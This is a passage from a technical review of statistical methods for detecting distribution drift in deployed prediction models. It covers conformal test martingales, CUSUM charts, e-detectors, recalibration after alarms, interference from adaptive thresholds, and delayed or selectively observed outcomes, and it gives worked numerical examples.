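A monitor with a lifetime limit δ on its chance of a false alarm must become slower to detect changes the longer it runs. Suppose it has already run for t outcomes, and divide the next t into windows of d outcomes each. To detect a change within d outcomes whenever it comes, the monitor must be able to raise an alarm in every window. But if there is no change, the total chance of an alarm across all t/d windows can't exceed δ, so in at least one window the chance is no more than δd/t. An alarm in that window requires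 evidence of about ln(t/(δd)). Outcomes supply evidence at a limited average rate, so the delay must grow with the logarithm of t.

Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove that the growth is unavoidable, even for a monitor that knows both distributions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas find the exact rate for changes that come late in a long stream. The shortest possible delay is about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where T is the number of outcomes before the change. The divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per outcome after the change. In the running example, it was 0.176 for misses and 0.307 for scores. Each tenfold increase in T therefore adds at least 13 outcomes to the delay for a monitor of misses, or 7.5 for a monitor of scores.

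The table uses the bets of 10% against 30% with a lifetime limit of 5%. The restarted versions would be slightly faster than shown, because gamblers who start shortly before or after the change also contribute.

| Quiet outcomes before the change | One gambler from the start | Restarts with PITMonitor's shares | Restarts with the slower-shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 70 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 680 | 96 | 81 |
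| 10,000 | 6,640 | 122 | 97 |
| 100,000 | 66,300 | 148 | 113 |

Restarting is therefore essential, while the choice of shares matters much less. PITMonitor's shares shrink with the square of the start time, so each tenfold increase in start time adds about twice the unavoidable minimum to the log evidence needed for an alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (September 2026) show that ordinary conformal martingales have the same weakness as the single gambler. In one of their examples, the gambler bets on the exact distribution of the scores after the change. The delay is still at least about 9% of the quiet period, because the bet loses money until the change comes.

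Their own method ranks each new score among all earlier ones but restarts the betting at every outcome, using a growing collection of bets. It also learns which ranks have recently become more common and reorders the ranks to match, using only earlier ranks so that the bets stay fair. They prove that its delay approaches the minimum as the quiet period gets longer. The fading signal is not a problem here, because a delay of order ln T adds few new scores to a pool of T old ones.

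The simulations tested a simpler version, with one fixed bet and no learning. The mean of normally distributed scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the researchers ran 50 streams for each length of the quiet period. The restarted version's median delay grew in proportion to ln T, and after the longest quiet period it was about 350 times shorter than the ordinary martingale's. This is good evidence for restarting, but the simulations didn't test how well the learning works on streams of realistic length. The restarted version was also very conservative. With a 5% limit, it raised a false alarm in only one of 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 outcomes.

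### Alarms only for harmful drift

The rank-based monitors react to any change in the scores, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts, one that barely affected a classifier's error rate and one that raised it substantially. The conformal martingales responded similarly to both. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds weights to these martingales so that they adapt to mild changes in the inputs.

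Podkopaev and Ramdas take a more direct approach and monitor the harm itself. The developer chooses a loss with a limited range, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, or the Brier score for stated probabilities. The average loss is called the risk. The monitor raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + tolerance.

U is an upper confidence bound on the risk before deployment and is computed once. L(t) is a lower confidence bound on the risk in deployment that is valid at all times simultaneously. It can be computed by having a separate gambler bet against each possible miss rate and taking the lowest rate whose gambler's wealth hasn't yet reached 1/δ. If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most 5%.

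Suppose the sets missed 10% of 1,000 test cases before deployment and the developer tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The simplest bound gives a U of 14.3%, so the alarm limit is 19.3%. If the miss rate rises to 14.7% and stays there, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. If the miss rate is 31.6% from the first day, the alarm comes after about 86 outcomes, provided the gambler happens to use the best bet. Bounds that account for the variance of the losses are tighter and shorten this delay.

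The researchers tested the method on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a miss-rate target of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage points. They added artificial fog at three levels, and only the densest consistently raised an alarm. In a test on handwritten digits, shifting the digit within the image harmed a classifier the most, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a human. A monitor that tracked visible changes in the inputs could easily have ranked the distortions' harm in the wrong order.

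When a stream drifts, L(t) bounds the average risk since monitoring began, so good early results dilute later harm. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 31.6% after 1,000 outcomes, the average takes another 754 outcomes to rise above 19.3%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average risk since the start, so it has the same problem.

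Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest Lorden's approach of starting a new test at every outcome. The average number of outcomes before a false alarm is then at least 1/δ, but the chance of ever raising one is no longer limited to δ. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 outcomes, so the developer has to choose a much smaller δ, such as one in 10,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful drift as a change-detection problem and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the change does more harm.

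### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a general recipe for turning fair bets into monitors with a guaranteed average run length. Instead of dividing one unit of wealth among all start times, each new gambler receives a full unit. If b(t) is the multiplier of a fair bet, the total wealth is

M(t) = b(t) × (M(t−1) + 1).

This is PITMonitor's update with w(t) replaced by 1. Without a change, fair bets add nothing on average, so the average wealth after t outcomes is at most t, the amount paid in. The same holds at any stopping time: average wealth when the monitor stops can't exceed the average number of outcomes until then. A monitor that stops at a wealth of 10,000 must therefore have an average run length of at least 10,000. This sum over start times is a generalized form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Keeping only the richest gambler gives a CUSUM version,

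M(t) = b(t) × max(M(t−1), 1).

At the same alarm level, the sum and the maximum (the CUSUM version) have the same guarantee, but the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the developer can't calculate a tighter alarm level for the maximum.

New gamblers start with full stakes however long the monitor has run, so a longer quiet period doesn't increase the detection delay. In the running example, the CUSUM version with a level of 10,000 takes about 52 outcomes to detect the doubled scores, whether they follow 100 quiet outcomes or 100,000. A monitor with a 5% limit on its lifetime chance of a false alarm takes 63 outcomes in the first case and 113 in the second, even with the slower-shrinking shares.

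This advantage depends on restarting the bets properly. Some earlier conformal monitors kept one long-running mixture of bets and computed the evidence since each start time by dividing the mixture's current wealth by its wealth at that time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct a case where the resulting delay grows with the square root of the guaranteed average run length, even though the mixture includes the right bet. This happens because most of the mixture's wealth ends up in whichever bet loses least during the quiet period. If the monitor instead restarts the whole mixture at every outcome, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the guaranteed average run length.

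A monitor with a guaranteed minimum average run length can still often raise false alarms early if its other runs are very long. For their restarted version, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that the chance of a false alarm within the first m outcomes is at most m divided by that minimum.

E-detectors need fewer assumptions than the likelihood-ratio chart. A developer can guard against an imperfect threshold by betting against every miss rate up to 12% at once. This bet multiplies the wealth by 1.88 after a miss and by 0.88 after a hit. It remains fair even if easy and hard cases alternate, provided the chance of a miss, given all earlier outcomes, never exceeds 12%. The wealth reaches 10,000 about 82 outcomes after the miss rate jumps to 31.6%, so this protection delays the alarm by about 30 outcomes.

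Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on eight seasons of basketball results. They assumed no particular distribution for the point differences, only that a game's margin never exceeds 80 points and that the Cleveland Cavaliers initially lost by at least one point on average. The monitor, with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

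## Recalibrating after an alarm

An alarm doesn't change the threshold, so the prediction sets keep missing the true value too often until the developer acts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a monitoring package that raises an alarm but leaves retraining or recalibration as a separate design choice. The basic response is to estimate when the change happened, discard the calibration scores from before that date, and fit a new threshold to the scores since.

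In the running example, a CUSUM chart of misses raises an alarm about 40 to 50 outcomes after the mean score doubles. Collecting another 100 to 200 scores brings the total to roughly 140 to 250 outcomes. The new threshold has a noise of 3 percentage points with 100 scores, or 2 points with 200.

### Which threshold to use during the refill

Most of the harm can come after the alarm. Keeping the old threshold until the calibration set is full leaves the miss rate at 31.6% and loses much of the benefit of early detection. In the table, the alarm is assumed to come after 40 outcomes, by which time the system has made about nine extra misses.

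| Threshold in use after the alarm | Extra misses in total |
|---|---|
| The old one, until there are 200 fresh scores | 52 |
| The old one, until there are 100 fresh scores | 30 |
| The 99th percentile of the old scores | 9 |
| Refitted after every fresh score | 7 |
| No alarm, moving window of 500 | 42 |

Keeping the old threshold while collecting 200 new scores is worse than using a moving window with no monitor. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile of the old scores, 4.605, is only a stopgap. It happens to restore exactly 90% coverage in this example, but if the mean score had tripled, the sets would still miss 21.5% of outcomes.

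If the developer refits the threshold after every fresh score, only nine scores are needed for useful prediction sets with 90% coverage on average. The split conformal rule then sets the threshold at the highest of the nine. But coverage varies from one set of nine scores to another, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary on average. With fewer than nine scores, a 90% prediction set has to include every candidate, so the developer may prefer to hand those cases to people.

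How long people would have to do the model's work during recalibration depends on how fast outcomes arrive. Collecting 100 to 200 scores takes a day or two at 100 outcomes a day, but three to seven months at one a day.

### Dating the change

A CUSUM chart can be used to estimate when the drift began, with no separate analysis, because the evidence behind the alarm starts just after the chart's last return to zero. The developer can therefore keep the scores since that return and discard the earlier ones.

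The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If 20 old scores remain among 100 new ones, the miss rate in the running example is 11.7% instead of 10%, a difference smaller than the threshold noise. If 500 old scores remain, it is 26%.

Scores from between the change and the alarm are a biased sample, even when the change is dated correctly. The alarm comes sooner when those scores happen to be high, so including them in the recalibration tends to raise the threshold. Scores collected after the alarm don't have this bias. If the drift has stopped, they are exchangeable with the next case's score, and the usual coverage guarantee applies.

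Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, give a confidence set for the date that assumes nothing about the distributions before and after the change. They test each candidate date in two directions:

- If the change happened at date t, the scores from t onward should be exchangeable. A gambler bets against this on their ranks, moving forward in time. High wealth means that t is too early.
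- The scores before t should also be exchangeable. Another gambler bets against this, moving backward from t. High wealth means that t is too late.

The dates that neither gambler rules out form the confidence set. The developer can safely treat data from after the latest date in the set as new and data from before the earliest date as old. They can also use the earliest date to decide which past predictions to review.

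Saha and Ramdas tested the method on a stream of handwritten digits that switched from threes to sevens at image 400. The 90% confidence set ran from image 395 to image 400. When the share of threes only fell from 80% to 20%, the set ran from image 396 to image 407.

The guarantee applies only if the change came before the alarm. If a monitor controls only the average run length, no confidence set can have a guarantee that also covers false alarms. If the monitor instead limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to 5%, a 90% set contains the true date of the change at least 85.5% of the time, counting false alarms.

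### DriftOCP: refits in rounds, with a reset

DriftOCP, a method by Liang and colleagues, automates detection, flushing and refilling. It divides the stream into stages and starts a new one at each alarm. Within a stage, it works in rounds whose maximum length triples each time, from 3 outcomes to 9, 27 and so on. Each round uses a fixed threshold, set from the previous round's scores.

After every outcome, DriftOCP scans all possible start times within the current round. For each one, it computes

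|covered outcomes since the start − 90% of all outcomes since the start| / √(outcomes since the start)

and raises an alarm if any of these values exceeds a constant σ. Scanning many start times is necessary because a period of too many misses can cancel out an earlier period of too few. The absolute value lets the test detect over-coverage as well.

After an alarm, DriftOCP goes back to a round of three outcomes and discards all earlier scores. It keeps the old threshold for those three outcomes because it has nothing better yet. In the running example, if the alarm comes after the change, the next rounds look like this:

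| Round | Outcomes | Source of the threshold | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Old threshold | 31.6% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 scores | 25.0% |
| 3 | 27 | 9 scores | 20.0% |
| 4 | 81 | 27 scores | 14.3% |
| 5 | 243 | 81 scores | 11.0% |

These rates assume that when several thresholds fit the previous round equally well, DriftOCP picks the lowest. The rates start high because DriftOCP uses the 90th percentile without the n + 1 correction. After 120 outcomes, the threshold comes from 81 scores and its noise is 3.3 points, much like that of a manual refill.

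**The regret bound.** Regret here is the sum of the gaps between true and target coverage. A threshold fitted to m scores typically has a gap of order 1/√m. DriftOCP uses it for the next 3m outcomes, so that round adds regret of order √m. The rounds grow so quickly that a stage's total regret has the same order as its last round's, which is about √L for a stage of L outcomes. N abrupt changes in T outcomes leave N + 1 stretches without change, and the square roots of their lengths add up to at most √((N+1)T). The full proof, which also accounts for detection delays, gives a bound of this order up to logarithmic factors.

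The matching lower bound comes from the same limit on precision. After a change, old scores may not help estimate the new threshold, and n new scores can determine it only to within about 1/√n in coverage at best.

For gradual drift, both bounds are of order √T + K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the total movement of the scores' cumulative distribution. If K is fixed, the average gap shrinks like T^(−1/3), the same rate as for a moving window of the best length.

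**The constant in the proof is far too high for practical use.** The proof sets σ to 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the outcome at which the round began. For a round that begins at outcome 1,093, σ is 69.5. If the scores double at the start of that round, the excess miss rate of 0.216 raises the test statistic to about 0.216√L after L outcomes, so an alarm would take about 103,000 outcomes. The round lasts only 2,187, so there is no alarm, and the threshold improves only at the scheduled refit when the round ends.

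With this constant, no stream could trigger an alarm in its first 9,840 outcomes, even if every set missed. The regret bound is still correct because it holds only up to constant factors.

In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set σ to 4 and required at least ten outcomes before an alarm. In the running example, these settings delay the alarm by about 340 outcomes on the average path, if the round lasts that long. Picking the most favorable start time shortens the delay somewhat, but it's still several times the CUSUM chart's 40 outcomes. Without drift, the statistic for a single start time has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a limit of 4 is 13 standard deviations away.

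The experiments used the four simulated streams described earlier, with 10,000 outcomes each. DriftOCP controlled its regret on all of them and performed about as well as adaptive conformal inference with the best step size for each stream, which a developer would know only in hindsight. But the abrupt changes were very large. If the prediction model were perfect, the first jump in noise would raise the miss rate from 10% to about 68%. A σ of 4 detects a rise that large in about 47 outcomes. The results support the design for large jumps but provide little evidence about moderate ones. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a σ of 4.

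### WATCH: adapt to changed inputs, raise an alarm for the rest

Some changes don't require discarding the old calibration scores. If a sepsis model's patients become younger on average, and the old data include many young patients, reweighting the old scores may be enough. But if a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis more severe in children, the old scores for children are wrong and reweighting can't fix them. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to tell these cases apart.

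WATCH runs two conformal test martingales. The main one tests the scores, and the other tests only the inputs. When the input martingale crosses a limit, WATCH stops adding cases to the calibration set and trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate the ratio of each kind of input's new frequency to its old one, and weights the old scores by this ratio. In the earlier example, where the share of hard cases grew from a quarter to half, each hard case would get a weight of 2 and each easy case a weight of 2/3.

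The same weights go into the prediction sets and the main martingale. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the estimated ratios are right, the weighted p-values are uniform again and the main martingale stops growing. If it keeps growing and raises an alarm, there are two possible explanations:

- If the input martingale has also detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for reweighting to work.
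- If it hasn't, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

This is a useful first guess, but both changes can happen together. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes accurate ratios, so a poor classifier can cause an alarm by itself.

Prinster and colleagues first tested harmless shifts on three data sets: medical spending, superconductors and bicycle rentals. Coverage stayed at or above 90%, but the unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three. WATCH raised none on average and made its intervals narrower. With mildly corrupted images, it cut unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 on CIFAR-10 photographs. It missed slightly more real changes on the digits and on mildly corrupted photographs, but fewer on severely corrupted photographs.

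They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, with a 1% limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability:

| Data set | WATCH, average delay | Unweighted martingale | Monitoring the miss rate directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 176 | 174 | 985 |
| Bicycle rentals | 183 | 183 | 685 |
| Medical spending | 121 | 121 | 514 |

The weights didn't speed up detection of these changes, so their benefit is fewer unnecessary alarms. The comparison with direct monitoring, which uses the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, is less one-sided than it looks, because the martingales respond to any change in the scores that the weights can't explain, while direct monitoring requires evidence that misses have increased. With restarted versions designed for an average run length of 20,000 outcomes, the delays were much closer, at 104 to 150 outcomes for WATCH and 107 to 224 for direct monitoring.

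### When an adaptive threshold hides the drift

Adaptive methods and miss-counting monitors interfere with each other. The adaptive method raises the threshold until misses return to 10%, which removes the excess misses that would trigger the monitor.

In the running example, suppose the developer uses threshold tracking and runs the CUSUM chart on the misses of the sets actually served. With a step of 0.05, the alarm comes after about 57 outcomes instead of 40. With a step of 0.1, the chart's average path peaks at 5.2, below the alarm level of 7, so an alarm requires an unlucky run of misses. With the default step from conformal PID control, about 0.68 here, the peak is 0.8 and the change barely shows on the chart.

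Tracking the threshold hides gradual drift from the chart more easily than a sudden shift. If the mean score rises from 1 to 2 over 2,000 outcomes, tracking with a step of 0.05 keeps the miss rate near 12.3%, which is too low for the chart to climb. If the threshold were frozen at 2.303, the miss rate would pass the chart's balance point of 18.6% after about 740 outcomes and reach 31.6% by the end.

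Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, observed the same effect with a real language model. Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored the ten options of exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and after 500 questions the stream switched to a single subject. They applied a frozen threshold and an adaptive one to the same scores:

| Stream after the switch | Misses, adaptive | Misses, frozen | Set size, adaptive | Set size, frozen |
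|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.1% | 12.6% | 8.84 | 8.63 |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 23.6% | 8.54 | 7.71 |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 48.6% | 8.89 | 5.65 |

Their monitor, which counted misses at the frozen threshold, raised an alarm on every stream that switched to either subject. The average size of the adaptive sets hardly changed, so a plot of set sizes would not have revealed the problem. The developer would have had to look at the threshold itself.

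There are three ways to keep the drift visible while the served threshold adapts:

To chart misses at a frozen threshold, the software stores the true answer's score for each outcome and checks whether that score exceeds the old threshold. The served sets can use a different threshold, so users still benefit from adaptation. The detection delay stays at about 40 outcomes. The developer should replace the frozen threshold after each confirmed change, or the chart will keep raising alarms about that change.

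**Chart the scores.** The adaptive threshold doesn't affect them, so the delay in the running example stays at about 23 outcomes.

**The threshold itself can be charted.** With a step of 0.05, it normally has a standard deviation of 0.15, and a limit five standard deviations above its usual value would be crossed after about 95 outcomes. This method is slower, and successive thresholds are so closely related that the usual false-alarm formulas don't apply, but it works even if nobody stored the scores. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar signal in interval widths. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. This is only one plotted event, so it doesn't show how reliable the signal is.

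WATCH avoids part of the conflict because it learns its weights from the inputs alone. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not, the weights stay the same and the change still shows up in the main martingale.

### False alarms and repeated alarms

A false alarm makes the developer discard good scores. If every alarm empties the calibration set and the error distribution never changes, the threshold noise averages about 0.53 divided by the square root of the average run length. That is 0.5 percentage points for a run length of 10,000 outcomes and 1.7 for 1,000. With a run length of 1,000, the threshold is about as noisy as one fitted once to 320 scores, no matter how many outcomes the service has collected.

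The developer should archive the old scores and use the new ones to check whether the alarm was real. Of the first 100 scores after the alarm, about 10 should exceed the old threshold if nothing has changed, and about 32 if the scores have doubled. The count reaches 20 only 0.2% of the time if nothing has changed, but more than 99% of the time if the scores have doubled. If the count is below 20, the developer can restore the old scores. This check will usually fail to detect a real but small change. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 14.7%, the count reaches 20 only about 9% of the time.

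A second alarm soon after a refill often comes from noise in the newly fitted threshold. With a 10% target, about 9% of thresholds fitted to 100 scores have a true miss rate above 14%, which makes false alarms far more frequent. Dubey and Huo avoid this by testing whether the miss rate exceeds an allowance instead of the target. The allowance is an upper confidence bound on the fitted threshold's true miss rate. For 100 scores and 98.75% confidence, it is 17.5%, so the monitor isn't designed to detect a rise from 10% to 17%.

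Frequent refits also need a shared error budget. If each of 100 independent refits has a 5% chance of an incorrect allowance, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong. Dubey and Huo divide a 5% budget among all the refits, including any that the developer computes but doesn't deploy. Later refits get smaller shares of the budget and therefore need larger allowances. With 1,000 scores per refit, the allowance grows from 12.1% to 15.0% over 100 refits.

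Resetting the monitor at every refit can hide a persistent problem. In one simulation, the system refitted every 100 questions while the miss rate stayed four points above the allowance. Monitors that restarted with each refit, each using a share of the false-alarm budget, detected the problem in 0.6% or 4.5% of streams, depending on how the budget was divided. A single betting process that carried its wealth across refits detected it in 99.9%. Carrying the wealth over is valid because each bet uses the allowance in force at the time. This approach suits refits made on a schedule or for reasons other than an alarm. After a confirmed alarm, the wealth has already crossed its limit, so the developer has to start a new monitor and allocate part of the false-alarm budget to it.

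Repeated alarms can also be correct. If the scores are still drifting, each refilled calibration set is out of date by the time it is full, so rolling recalibration works better than repeated flushing. If the data keeps moving between the same two or three states, such as seasons or topics, the developer can keep a calibration set for each and switch between them.

### Refit, roll back or retrain

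An alarm shows that something has changed but not how to fix it. The three-martingale retraining rule in *Retrain or not retrain* keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability at 3% or less. That limits how often a team retrains when nothing has changed, but some real changes can be fixed with less work than retraining.

The quickest check is to run the stored buffer through the current system, which separates model drift from data drift without new outcomes.

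| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A broken data feed or wrong setting | Fix it and keep the old threshold |
| Coverage has dropped on the stored buffer | Roll back, or refit on the buffer right away |
| Only the mix of inputs has changed | Reweight the old scores, or refit on recent ones |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Refit on fresh outcomes, then consider retraining |

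Rolling back is the fastest remedy when a new version caused the problem, and it restores accuracy as well as coverage, but it doesn't correct for drift in the data. The old model also needs its own threshold. When Dubey and Huo replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version a third of that size, the average miss rate was 9.9% with a threshold fitted to the smaller model's scores and 16.4% with one fitted to the larger model's.

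Retraining is worth considering when a refit restores coverage but leaves the prediction sets too large to be useful. In a second set of simulations, Liang and colleagues changed the mean or spread of the inputs twice and compared a linear model that kept learning with one trained once on 100 cases. Both used drift detection to reset their thresholds. The model that kept learning produced narrower intervals and steadier coverage. The small errors in the fixed model's coefficients probably mattered more as the inputs moved away from its training data.

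Retraining takes longer to help than refitting the threshold, because the developer has to hold back some of the new outcomes for calibration. With 300 outcomes since the change, reserving 200 for calibration leaves 100 for training, which is enough to adjust an intercept and slope but rarely enough to retrain a large model. The developer can refit the threshold first and retrain once there are enough new outcomes for both training and calibration. Dubey and Huo recommend choosing the new model before drawing its calibration cases, so that the choice can't bias the threshold.

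## When outcomes are late, selective or missing

The rolling, adaptive and sequential methods described so far use each outcome before the next case arrives, which many services can't do. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait a month for outcomes, and a filter that blocks an email may never learn whether the email was harmful. Late outcomes slow these methods down and can make an adaptive threshold swing back and forth. If the model's decisions affect which outcomes appear, the observed miss rate is biased. With no outcomes at all, a developer can still detect changes in the model or its inputs, but not every loss of coverage.

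### What a delay costs each method

Suppose every outcome arrives D cases late. For the first D cases after a change, all the arriving outcomes still predate it, so monitors and moving windows can't respond. In the running example, where the scores double, this adds 0.216 × D extra misses. The table shows the cost of a delay of 500 cases:

| Method | Cases needed, no delay | Cases needed, D = 500 | Extra misses, no delay | Extra misses, D = 500 |
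|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM chart of misses, until the alarm | 40 | 540 | 9 | 117 |
| CUSUM chart of scores, until the alarm | 23 | 523 | 5 | 113 |
| Moving window of 500, until full recovery | 500 | 1,000 | 42 | 150 |

A more sensitive monitor helps little when the delay is long. Charting the scores instead of the misses shortens the wait by 17 cases, which is nearly half the wait when outcomes are immediate but only 3% of it when they arrive 500 cases late. A hospital with 100 patients a day and a 30-day outcome has a delay D of 3,000 cases, so about 650 extra misses would occur before the first useful outcome arrived. A refit at a known model update doesn't have to wait, because the stored buffer already has its outcomes.

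After an alarm, outcomes keep arriving for cases the model has already handled, so the developer can collect fresh calibration scores without waiting out the delay of D cases a second time. If the model has changed since handling them, the developer can rescore the stored inputs with the new model.

Outcomes can also arrive at different speeds. A hospital learns of a death on the day it happens, but can't record a survival until day 30. If the software uses outcomes as they arrive, deaths are over-represented among the latest cases. Waiting the full period for every patient avoids this bias. The team behind the COVID-19 survival calculator did this, with a period of 28 days.

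A substitute outcome that arrives sooner can shorten the delay. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of replacing 90-day readmission with 30-day readmission, which cuts the wait by two thirds. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time, so the developer still needs some real outcomes to check them.

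### Delayed feedback makes adaptive thresholds overshoot

With a delay, threshold tracking becomes

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t−D) − α).

The software keeps raising the threshold in response to old misses, even after the threshold has reached the right level. Near that level, an error x in the threshold changes the miss rate by about −f x, where f is the density of the scores there. On average, x therefore follows

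dx/dt = −η f x(t−D).

The product η f D determines what happens. Below 1/e, or 0.37, the threshold settles without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, or 1.57, it overshoots but eventually settles. Above 1.57, it never settles. Before the change in the running example, f is 0.1, which gives these limits:

| Step η | Overshoots if D is above | Never settles if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 314 |
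| 0.1 | 37 | 157 |
| 0.68 (the default for conformal PID control) | 5 | 23 |

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with a step of 0.005 has roughly the same limits as the first row.

After the scores double, the threshold should rise from 2.303 to 4.605. With η = 0.05 and D = 300, its average path rises to about 6.5 before turning back, and the miss rate falls to 4%. The extra misses total 46, the same as without a delay, because the updates have to add up to the same change in the threshold. But the system first makes about 84 extra misses and later offsets 38 of them with oversized sets.

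With the default PID step and D = 100, the threshold cycles even when nothing has changed. In each cycle of about 1,100 cases, roughly 90 prediction sets in a row are empty and most of the others contain nearly every candidate. Average coverage is still 90%, so this procedure also meets the long-run guarantee even though its sets are useless.

Delay also weakens the guarantee. Without a delay, ACI with a step of 0.005 can exceed its target number of misses by at most 21. With a delay of 100, that limit rises to about 111, because up to 100 further misses may still be unreported when the working level first falls below zero.

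The developer can prevent the swings by reducing the step in proportion to the delay, which makes the threshold adapt more slowly. Alternatively, the software can store each score and, when the outcome arrives, compare that score with the current threshold instead of the one used at the time. The threshold then settles however long the delay D is, and its response time increases by the length of the delay. But the long-run guarantee then covers the misses that each day's threshold would have made on older cases instead of the misses in the sets that users received, and in a seasonal stream the two can be very different.

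### When the model's decisions affect the outcomes

Predictions often change outcomes. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) study a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the predicted risk and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk without follow-up, and the appointments prevent half of the readmissions. Only 20 patients are readmitted instead of 40, so a calibration chart signals that the model overstates risk, even though readmissions fell because clinicians acted on its correct predictions.

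In other services, the model's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. In the earlier example, a quarter of the cases are hard and have a 28% miss rate, while the rest are easy and have a 4% miss rate. The overall miss rate is 10%. If people review all the hard cases but only a random 5% of the easy ones, the miss rate among reviewed cases is 25%. An adaptive method using those outcomes would raise the threshold even though overall coverage is on target.

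The standard correction weights each observed outcome by one divided by its probability of being observed. Here the hard cases get a weight of 1 and the easy ones a weight of 20, which brings the estimated miss rate back to 10%. The weighted estimate is noisier, because a single miss among the easy cases counts as 20. If people never review easy cases, no weight can correct the estimate. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate, because clinicians then follow its recommendations almost every time.

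The study compares six CUSUM designs, combining three definitions of a fault with two sources of data. The first definition is a drop in the share of the model's yes or no predictions that turn out right. The second is the same drop within subgroups. The third is overconfidence, meaning predicted risks that are more extreme than the true risks in some subgroup. The data come either from settings where clinicians choose treatments freely or from settings where treatment is partly randomized.

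The first two definitions require weighting and, when clinicians choose treatments freely, a preliminary study to estimate how often each kind of patient gets each treatment. The third requires neither, because the model predicts a separate risk for each treatment and the chart compares the outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment the patient received. But if clinicians act on information that the model lacks, such as how frail a patient looks, patients with and without follow-up differ in ways the chart can't adjust for. No test on the same data can rule this out.

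The simulations covered twelve ways that readmission risk could rise after 500 patients. The researchers limited each chart's chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients. The overconfidence charts were consistently the most powerful of the six designs. A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected the change fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because follow-ups had already made the model look worse before the change. It was among the slowest in other settings. Randomizing treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, the less common treatment, and slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. The simulated clinicians used no information that the model lacked, so the results don't show how the charts perform when clinicians do use such information.

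### Buying a random sample of outcomes

A developer can avoid selection bias by paying for outcomes on a random sample of cases, for example by having experts label them. This lengthens every detection delay, which must be divided by the sampling rate. At a rate of 5%, the 40-outcome delay of the chart of misses becomes 800 cases, during which the system makes about 173 extra misses. False alarms also become rarer per case, so the developer can lower the alarm level. Lowering it from 7 to 4 restores an average run length of very roughly 15,600 cases and cuts the delay to about 455 cases.

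The best sampling rate depends on what misses and labels cost. With the original alarm level, a sampling rate p causes about 8.6/p extra misses per change and uses p labels per case. If changes come every N cases and a miss costs as much as c labels, the total cost is lowest at

p = √(8.6 c / N).

For a miss that costs ten labels and a change every 10,000 cases, the best rate is about 9%.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use random samples to decide whether a model may keep operating. Their system, Drift2Act, draws cases at random from a recent window, obtains their outcomes and computes an upper bound on the model's error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system hands cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining. The bound is the observed error rate plus

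√( ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n) )

for n sampled outcomes and a failure probability of δ. It remains valid even if the system decides how many outcomes to buy while looking at the results. With n = 100 and δ = 5%, it adds 25 percentage points.

The bound has to hold at every time step, so the system also divides δ among the steps, which makes later bounds looser. At step 1,000, certifying an error rate below 20% takes about 370 outcomes with no errors, or about 1,600 if the observed error rate is 10%. The bound stays valid when outcomes arrive late, but there are fewer outcomes to compute it from. The window also has to end D cases in the past, so the bound doesn't cover the most recent cases.

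The experiments delayed outcomes by 50 steps and set an error limit of 20%. On tissue images from different hospitals, Drift2Act reportedly never exceeded the limit and recovered from drift in 62 steps. Without the bound, it exceeded the limit on seven steps and took 98 steps to recover. These figures are inconsistent, because the paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate returns to the limit, so a recovery of 62 steps should mean at least 62 steps above it. The system detected drift after about 20 steps, before any outcome from after the change could have arrived, so it must have used signals that need no outcomes, such as changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence. Certifying performance from random samples is sound, but these results don't establish how well Drift2Act works.

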